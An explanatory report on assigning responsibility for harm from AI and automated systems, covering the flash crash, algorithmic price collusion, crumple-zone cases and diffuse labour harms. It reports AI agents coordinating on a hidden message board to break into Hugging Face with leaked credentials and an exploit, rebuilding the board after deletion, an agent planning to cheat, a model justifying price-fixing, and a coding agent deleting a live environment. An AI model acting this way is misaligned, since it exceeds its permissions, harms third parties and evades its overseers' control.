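### Feedback: the flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates US share trading, explained this "flash crash" that September in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of the report.

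Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the markets. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the software sold faster. In about 15 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

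A simplified model shows how two rules that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and the software sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If each contract it sells changes hands only once, its sales level off at about 990 a minute. If each changes hands five times, they level off at about 1,640, and if ten times, at 9,000. If each changes hands 12 times, sales keep growing, because each contract sold leads the software to sell 1.08 more in the next minute.

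Safety features made things worse because many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. This protected each firm but removed buyers from the market when they were most needed. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The E-mini began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where it trades, halted trading for five seconds.

The regulators' staff described the crash as an interaction that began with one large, badly timed sale. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade, and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. In a 2014 draft, the researchers had written that these traders "did not cause" the crash but contributed to it. An investigator looking for a program that malfunctioned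 that day would probably not have found one among these firms. The staff report and the paper aren't independent, because the report drew on an early version of the research and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Almost five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, puts his alleged profit at $40 million. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's complaint that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish that the market would have avoided the crash without him.

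Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, studied both completed trades and waiting orders, millisecond by millisecond. Sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, so the researchers thought it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash. They found the regulators' explanation sufficient, but added a new finding that reports of trades in a large index fund started reaching the market late as the crash began. Prices recovered just after these reports began to be labeled as delayed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the delay was a cause or a symptom. Analysts can't settle this by replaying the afternoon, because they don't have the trading programs that were running.

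### Tacit coordination: high prices without an agreement

Competition authorities usually prove price fixing with evidence of an agreement. Pricing programs may be able to keep prices high without one. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using simulated firms that sold competing products. Each firm's program learned by trial and error to maximize that firm's own profit. In every round, it chose one of 15 prices, knowing only what each firm had charged in the round before. The programs had no other way to communicate.

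In the main version, each unit cost 1 to produce. Two firms would have charged about 1.47 under ordinary competition and about 1.92 acting as a single monopoly. The programs settled on prices between these levels and, depending on how they learned, gained roughly 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. The share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels. A firm therefore gained little by cutting its price.

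The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a simulated market where costs and demand stayed the same. A shop that changed its price once an hour would need 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. It could train its program in a simulation first, but rivals' programs might behave differently in the real market.

Language models remove much of this obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents built on GPT-4 set prices in a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, sales and profits, and its own notes. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. They ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but they were higher when the instructions didn't mention that undercutting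 a competitor usually increases sales. A shop owner could easily leave out that sentence without meaning to raise prices.

Investigators who examined either firm's program alone would see it maximizing profit, as its owner had asked. They would have more evidence in an Anthropic evaluation that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and then justified it anyway.

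### Shared communication: the agents of July 2026

Unlike the pricing programs, the agents that broke into Hugging Face discussed what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model. Agents chose their own names, and several contributed something important:

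- PHASEONE10841 started the main message board and asked the others whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.
- 38148c found working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. It later uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal files.
- CURRENT repeated that exploit and posted it on the board, after which hundreds of agents turned to the attack.
- JAN183411 was the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and it became a main coordinator.

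A fifth agent, PHASEONE[big], was the busiest organiser on the board, sending about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. But Wijk and colleagues don't consider it a primary coordinator of the attack, and it seems to have lost interest when the attack didn't help with its own plan to cheat.

PHASEONE10841, which founded the board, was probably replaceable. Other agents had begun exchanging messages by a different route about five hours earlier, and it didn't know about them. It is harder to say whether another agent would have found the credentials. Losing many agents at once clearly mattered. The attack wound down after a large share of them stopped running early on 12 July, including all the central coordinators the investigators had identified. Poor results had probably also made the remaining agents less likely to continue.

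The group influenced what its members did. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. One gave its reason as "task impossible, peers doing it." Agents on the board sometimes restrained each other too. When one asked whether it could email a dataset's owner from a computer the agents had hacked, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first complied.

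Most of the swarm's members were copies of the same model, so the harm can be attributed partly to that model's tendencies, which retraining might change. But Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Tests of one agent at a time could therefore have missed the danger.

### What would it mean to name the culpable one?

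A natural test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular system. If it would not have, lawyers call that system a "but-for" cause. Suppose a neighbourhood's electricity network fails when the load exceeds 10 megawatts (MW). Two competing companies charge customers' electric cars, and each company's software starts charging at 11 p.m., when electricity becomes cheap. Each service adds 3 MW. Everyone else uses 6 MW on an ordinary night and 8 MW on a cold one.

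| Charging services running | Ordinary night | Cold night |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 MW, power stays on | 8 MW, power stays on |
| Only one | 9 MW, power stays on | 11 MW, power fails |
| Both | 12 MW, power fails | 14 MW, power fails |

On the ordinary night, removing either service would have prevented the failure, so each is a but-for cause. Each company could truthfully say its rival's software caused the failure. Attributing all the harm to each service would count the damage twice.

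On the cold night, each company could correctly say that the power would have failed even without its service, yet the network would have coped if neither service had been charging. The companies behaved identically on both nights, but under the test, both count as causes on one night and neither does on the other.

A broader test counts a system as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. On the cold night, one charging service and the 8 MW of other use were enough, but the 8 MW alone was not. Both services are therefore causes on both nights. By the same reasoning, so is every household that had a heater on. The test identifies contributors, but deciding which of them did wrong requires a separate standard.

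People usually blame someone only if that person had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's orders, neither he nor anyone else could have predicted that effect.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that when many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the outcome. He called this the "problem of many hands." Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) applied the idea to software, using the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, managers and hospital staff can all contribute to such a failure without any one of them seeming to deserve all the blame.

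In a 2004 paper, Andreas Matthias described a different problem, the "responsibility gap." If a machine keeps learning after it leaves its maker, neither the maker nor the user may be able to predict or control what it does. It may then be unfair to blame either one, and the machine can't bear the blame.

The flash crash is mostly a problem of many hands, because many people and firms made choices that contributed to it. The pricing experiments come closer to a responsibility gap, since no one chose the high prices and a shop owner might not expect them. An owner who has read the research has less of an excuse. A gap is even harder to argue for with OpenAI, because one of its teams had noticed problematic behaviour in late May.

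### Giving responsibility to whoever controls the environment

People can decide who must prevent a harm without first deciding whom to blame for it. Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on research that separates culpability from "active responsibility," a duty to prevent future harm that can be assigned in advance. They borrow the term "place manager" from criminology for whoever controls the setting, such as a building's landlord. In the electricity example, the place manager would be the network's operator, who could require the two services to start charging at different times without knowing which company had caused an earlier failure.

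The idea works fairly well for the flash crash. The Chicago exchange halted trading for five seconds without needing a theory of what was wrong, and the price stabilised when trading resumed, though Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the labels on the delayed reports also helped the recovery. But the exchange controlled only its own market, and individual shares kept falling elsewhere. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on a rule that paused trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In this case, an authority whose rules could cover every exchange had to take responsibility.

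Someone still had to bear the losses. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from prices minutes earlier, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. A rule like this can divide losses without identifying a culprit, but the cutoff is arbitrary.

The reply is weakest for pricing. If the firms sell through one online marketplace, its owner could list sellers that cut their prices first, making undercutting profitable again. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not object to high prices. If the firms sell through their own websites or shops, only the government controls the environment. A competition authority would have to judge whether a price was too high without knowing what it would have been under competition. Calvano and colleagues could calculate that figure only because they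 had designed the market.

It works best for the July agents, because OpenAI controlled the tests, the software repository and the main model. The company should have isolated the agents from one another, regardless of which one would otherwise have started the board. But being responsible doesn't guarantee success. The agents had a new board running within days of OpenAI erasing the old one.

Control would be more divided if agents from several companies met on a public website. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, some agents left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents. GitHub could delete such messages, but only the companies running the agents could see the agents' instructions or shut them down. A duty on GitHub alone would not stop the agents from meeting elsewhere, so the companies running them would also need a duty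 to prevent unauthorized contact.

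## Does the blame fall on the human operator?

When many people and machines contribute to an accident, the person closest to the controls may get all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The operator's reputation suffers, while people go on trusting the technology. The responsibility gap concerns cases where nobody seems to deserve the blame, and Elish argues that the public may then blame whoever was on duty.

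### How a crumple zone forms

Automation takes over the routine work first, which leaves the operator mostly watching, so attention drifts and skills fade. Designers can't foresee every situation, and many systems hand control back to the operator when a sensor fails or conditions become too unusual, which is often when the job is hardest. After an accident, investigators and journalists look for someone who could have prevented it, and the operator was there and usually did something wrong.

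Official rules can reinforce the tendency to blame the operator. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. An autopilot that hands over a plane few pilots could control hasn't malfunctioned by that standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

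Elish sees the same pattern in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No instrument showed the level directly, so they estimated it from a tank that stayed full. Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error.

The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped blame. Elish points out that they could tell the machine had malfunctioned only when patients complained of pain. The overdoses also became public almost two years after the first one, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. An operator is therefore most likely to become a crumple zone when the news comes before the investigation and the operator had some chance to step in. Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so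 they can't show how often operators take the blame this way.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

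The captain was resting, and the less experienced of the two copilots was flying. The table follows the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the crew saw and heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot takes control and raises the nose | One speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60, and a stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
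| 2:10:36 | The plane has climbed to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots | That display is correct again, but the standby display is still wrong |
| 2:10:51 | The copilot increases thrust and keeps raising the nose | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns, with the plane falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops |
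| About 2:12:17 | The copilot lowers the nose | The stall warning starts again |
| 2:14:28 | The plane hits the ocean | |

The warning stopped because the software discarded its readings of the wings' angle when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by raising the nose again, which silenced it. The BEA thinks it was already too late to recover by then, but the crew had no way to know that.

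Other parts of the cockpit also misled the crew. The crew received no message that the speed readings disagreed, and no instrument showed the wings' angle to the oncoming air. Guidance bars on the main display vanished and reappeared, and may have made the copilot think that climbing was correct. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

The BEA's summary of the accident lists six events, and five are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. Its explanations come afterwards and include training, cockpit displays and poor use of earlier reports. A reader who stopped after the first list would conclude that the pilots caused the crash. Elish found that American news outlets emphasized that conclusion.

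Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way before. Airbus, the airline and the regulators knew this and worked on the sensors, and Air France had its first plane refitted two days before the crash. The companies and regulators considered the remaining risk under control because crews had a procedure to follow. Because the earlier flights had ended safely, the companies and regulators didn't notice that crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. They treated the near misses as a sensor problem and missed the evidence that the pilots, who were the planned safeguard, weren't working as one.

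French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the 2009 crash. In 2023, a court acquitted both of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. It still held them liable under civil law (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). In May 2026, an appeal court convicted both and fined each the maximum of €225,000.

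AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the appeal court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the first court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions, and that nothing could be held against the pilots. It took 17 years after the crash for a criminal court to look beyond the pilots' actions. Both companies will appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict*.

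### Two crashes on the road

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down. Elish writes that the first headlines were about the self-driving car. After video showed Vasquez glancing at her lap, attention moved to her, and the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault.

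The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 final report that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. To limit false alarms, it had also programmed the software to wait one second before responding to sudden hazards. The car alerted Vasquez about 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

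The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked its recordings of them. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

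Vasquez fits Elish's definition only partly, because the NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber relied on her alone to correct its software's mistakes while she watched a car that usually drove itself, and only she faced criminal charges.

A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

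In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. McGee had testified that he trusted the car to brake for obstacles. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that he was speeding and that his foot on the accelerator had overridden the system. Although the jury put most of the blame on the driver, it also found a fault in the product that a crash report marked "driver error" would have left out.

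### When a company calls it user error

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the account, which came from four unnamed people. Engineers had allowed the agent, Kiro, to change a customer-facing system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment.

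Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment.

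If the newspaper's account is right, Amazon's explanation is true but incomplete. The deletion would not have happened without both the broad permissions and the agent's decision to delete the environment instead of making a smaller repair, but Amazon named only the permissions. To rule out the agent's decision as a cause, it would have to show that engineers with the same permissions delete whole environments about as often when they work by hand. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is a much weaker claim.

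Amazon has since required a second person to approve changes to live systems. This will probably prevent some outages, but it also gives the company another person to blame for the next outage. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The firm behind the survey sells code-checking software and benefits from the finding, but the gap is large.

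*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked for patterns in company responses across 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors had tagged 163 news reports as responses. Only five were official public statements from the developer or the organisation using the system. Others quoted a company's reply to journalists or regulators, and these replies often blamed the user or a third party. After a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said customers could tailor it to their own practice.

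A response was no more likely when it was clear who was responsible. One organisation had both built and run the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. When businesses had built products on a large technology company's language model, the researchers found no response from the model's developer. Only 48 incidents had any response, so these patterns are tentative. The study doesn't measure how often companies blamed operators.

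Public blame can also fall on the manufacturer. The database includes 41 Tesla crashes, and in several the car hit a parked emergency vehicle. Richards and colleagues found that journalists blamed Tesla in such cases. Repeated crashes of the same kind may make it harder to believe that each driver made a separate mistake.

### What happens to the count

If a company files an event as human error, it may never be recorded as an AI danger signal. This adds to the other reasons for missing reports, and it distorts the record most where a person approves the AI's work, because that person can always be blamed.

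Suppose agents do the same number of similar tasks with and without human approval, and each group of tasks leads to 100 harmful events. Companies attribute 10% of the events to human error when nobody approved the action and 70% when somebody did, so they record 90 AI incidents without approval and 30 with it. A regulator would conclude that human approval prevents two-thirds of the harm and might require approval more often, although it prevented none of the harm in this example.

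The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems and stop them, so there may be a human operator to blame in the uses where regulators most need an accurate count of incidents. A provider's duty to report also depends on a likely causal link between its system and the harm, and a provider that blames the operator may decide there isn't one.

The US crash-reporting rule for automated vehicles mostly avoids this problem. It covers certain crashes in which the driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault. A similar rule for agents could require a report whenever an agent performed or proposed the action that caused serious harm, even if a person had approved it. The report could have separate fields for the agent's action and the person's decision.

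Such a rule shouldn't cover every event in which AI played a part. If agents write most of a company's code, nearly every outage will involve their work, so a count of those outages would be a poor measure of danger.

### When the operator really is at fault

Operators are sometimes careless or reckless, and excusing all of them would give them less reason to pay attention. Vasquez was looking at her phone, and the jury in the Tesla case had good reason to give McGee most of the blame.

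A company can also blame the AI to excuse itself. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ruled on a customer's claim that Air Canada's chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds. The airline argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. If a company gives an agent unlimited permissions and then reports that the AI "went rogue", the incident will be recorded as misalignment even though bad management was largely the cause.

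Investigators can compare the operator's situation with what a competent person could have done in it.

| What to check | Suggests the operator was at fault | Suggests the system or its owner was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Enough to notice, decide and act | Control came back seconds before the harm |
| Information displayed | The danger was plain | The display hid the danger or contradicted itself |
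| Authority to stop | The operator could stop the system freely | Stopping required permission or brought a penalty |
| Training | The operator had practised this situation | Nobody had prepared the operator for it |
| Other operators | Most handle the same situation well | Most make the same mistake |

In the Air France case, the displays and the training are evidence that the companies were at fault, but the comparison with other crews is mixed. Earlier crews had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false, so the BEA thought another crew could easily have failed to react too. But those crews had not strayed far from their flight paths, so the copilot's long pull on the stick was unusual even though his confusion was common. Poor training may explain much of that pull too, but the evidence supports shared responsibility better than the appeal court's finding that the companies were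 "solely and entirely" responsible.

For agents, approval logs could provide much of this evidence. They can show the text of each request, how long it was on the screen and how many others the person handled that day. Someone who approves 400 requests in eight hours has at most 72 seconds for each. If the log shows that they typically took two seconds, the approval was a formality, and the company should have known.

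A company could also add harmless requests with deliberate mistakes to the queue. If reviewers catch nine out of ten, a reviewer who misses an obvious mistake may have been careless. If they catch three out of ten, the approval step doesn't work, regardless of who is on duty.

These checks depend on access to the records. In the Tesla case, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that the company had said it couldn't find. Tesla called this an honest mistake. Unless Amazon shares its records of the Kiro outage, outsiders can't tell whether the engineer approved a request to delete the environment or never saw one.

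## Can harm spread thinly over a population be traced to AI?

A crash or an outage leaves records that help investigators work out what the operator saw and did. Suppose instead a chatbot makes a small share of its users depressed. Depression is common, and no log shows which cases would have happened anyway. Researchers comparing groups of people may find more cases than expected in one group, but they usually can't tell which ones the chatbot caused.

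### What a causal claim needs

Under the but-for test, AI has harmed a population if there would have been less harm without it. Researchers can't observe the same people over the same period both with and without AI, so they need a comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The best way to get one is to decide at random who uses the product. If the groups are large, they will be alike in nearly every other respect, so any clear difference in their health or income must come from the product.

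Once most people use AI, few are left to compare them with, and those few are probably unusual in other ways, such as their age or occupation. People also choose how much to use it, so heavy users may already differ from everyone else. Suppose 2 million of a country's 10 million adults are lonely, and that 20% of lonely adults and 5% of the others become depressed in a year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Half of the lonely adults and a tenth of the others use one heavily. Then 13% of heavy users become depressed, compared with 7% of everyone else, even though the chatbot caused none of the depression.

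AI can also affect people who never use it. An applicant who writes her own letters still competes with people who send out hundreds written by AI. If AI harms users and non-users equally, comparing the two groups will not show the harm.

Delays make such harm harder to trace to AI. A growth that a doctor misses today may take ten years to become a cancer. Developers replace their models within months, so a two-year study may describe a product that no longer exists. To separate one version's effects from another's, outsiders would also need records of who used which version and for how long, and the developers hold those records.

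### How large a harm has to be before it shows

Suppose a country expects B deaths from some cause this year. If the deaths are independent of one another, chance alone will typically move the actual count up or down by about the square root of B. Researchers usually treat a rise as real only if it exceeds 1.96 times that amount, because chance produces a deviation that large only one time in 20. A true excess must be about 2.8 times the square root of B to have an 80% probability of passing this test.

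| What is counted | Expected number | Typical variation | Smallest excess with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common cause of death, if only chance moves the count | 50,000 | 224 | about 630 (1.3%) |
| The same cause, if the count also varies for unexplained reasons | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 (5.6%) |
| A rare injury | 10 | 3.2 | about 9 (90%) |

This illustration is idealized because it assumes that researchers know the expected number exactly, which they never do. The shortcut is also too generous for very small counts. For the rare injury, an exact calculation gives an excess of 11 or 12.

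The second row is the most realistic for a common harm. If 25 million people in the country used a product that killed 2,000 of them a year, or one in 12,500, the deaths would probably not be noticeable in the national count, whereas 12 cases of the rare injury caused by a product probably would be.

Detecting an excess in the count also doesn't establish its cause. If deaths rose by 3,000 in the year a new chatbot came out, the cause might have been a recession.

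### Young workers: AI or remote work?

The diffuse harm with the most data is to entry-level employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from ADP, which processes wages for many US employers. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

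Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% measures AI's effect only if exposed and unexposed jobs would have grown at the same rate without AI, and they hadn't done so earlier. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the first 13 points of that fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17 unexplained. They call their findings descriptive and say they do not estimate a causal effect.

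They also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed.

| What the researchers held constant | Relative fall in employment by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How common remote work is | 15.2 points |
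| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

With all three held constant, the uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. But holding education constant may remove some of AI's own effect. Language models are best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, so a job may be exposed to AI partly because it calls for a college education. If graduates' jobs were suffering for an unrelated reason, such as lost schooling in the pandemic, the estimate that holds education constant is the better one. The payroll data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

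Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners they rarely see, so employers prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that moved to remote work are mostly the ones exposed to AI, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they tested either factor alone, high exposure to it was associated with a fall of around five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested both together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect shrank, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero.

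With a correlation that high, researchers need roughly two and a half times as much data to separate the two causes as they would if the causes were unrelated. Counting more hires doesn't help much, because exposure differs only between occupations, and there are only several hundred of those. The answer depends on the occupations that are more exposed to one cause than to the other. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, are exposed to AI but must work on site, while lawyers and family therapists are less exposed to AI and can often work from home.

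Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations whether or not the work could be done remotely. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring, so the disagreement seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online résumés and job advertisements and identified junior workers by position and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and identified them by age.

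Payroll data also have a weakness, because ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

Other studies point in both directions:

- Fortune (2026) described research by Federal Reserve economists, who found that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic.
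- Tedeschi (2026), in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market*, a review for the payments company Stripe, cites linked US Census records. Graduates from the tenth of college majors most exposed to AI had first earnings about 13% lower after late 2022, relative to less exposed majors. He also cites a Finnish study that found no systematic displacement.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought AI use might at last be widespread enough to matter. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees.
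- In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the jobs most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Bertheau (2026), in *L’IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes*.
- In Canada the pattern was the reverse. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily replace.

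AI is probably a partial cause in the United States. The payroll study's best evidence is that young people's employment fell in occupations where workers mostly hand tasks over to AI, but not in those where they mostly use AI to help with tasks. Remote work wouldn't obviously produce that difference. But the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole 19% to AI, and AI's share could be small.

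There may not even be a single correct share to attribute to AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine written tasks that AI could then take over. If employers cut a job only because of both remote work and AI, each is fully a cause, like the two car-charging services that overloaded the network, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

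The division still matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler consider their result good news, because companies can learn to train beginners remotely, whereas job losses caused by AI might need much stronger measures. A subsidy for training new staff would help somewhat in either case.

### Jobs that nobody advertised

The payroll study attributes the fall in young people's employment to reduced hiring and finds no increase in departures that could explain it. So the harm falls mostly on people who didn't get a job, many of whom never applied because the employer never advertised one. They have no event to report and no reason to suspect that AI was involved.

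Unsurprisingly, incident databases contain little about such harm. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford 2025) examined two of the main ones in August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no way to filter for workers, so Ledford searched the news reports behind its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace" and read the results. He judged that 57 incidents involved harm to workers from AI in the workplace, typically involving shift-scheduling software, recruitment tools or deaths at work. Searching for "unemployment" led to eight incidents, four of which qualified.

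The OECD's monitor labels incidents that affect workers, and Ledford found 600 in the United States since the start of 2023. But the label covers both people AI replaces and people who build AI. The monitor marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. Workers appeared especially often in arts and entertainment, which Ledford suspects is partly due to news coverage of disputes such as the Hollywood strikes.

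Sidhu and colleagues raise the further problem of how to count diffuse harm. Nobody has settled whether a model that does a little harm to many people has caused one incident or many.

### Doctors who get used to AI

Skill loss has been easier to study than employment because hospitals already measure how well doctors perform some tasks. One such measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In 20 randomized trials, AI that marks suspicious spots on the colonoscopy video raised this rate by about eight percentage points on average.

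Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how doctors performed when the AI was off. Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

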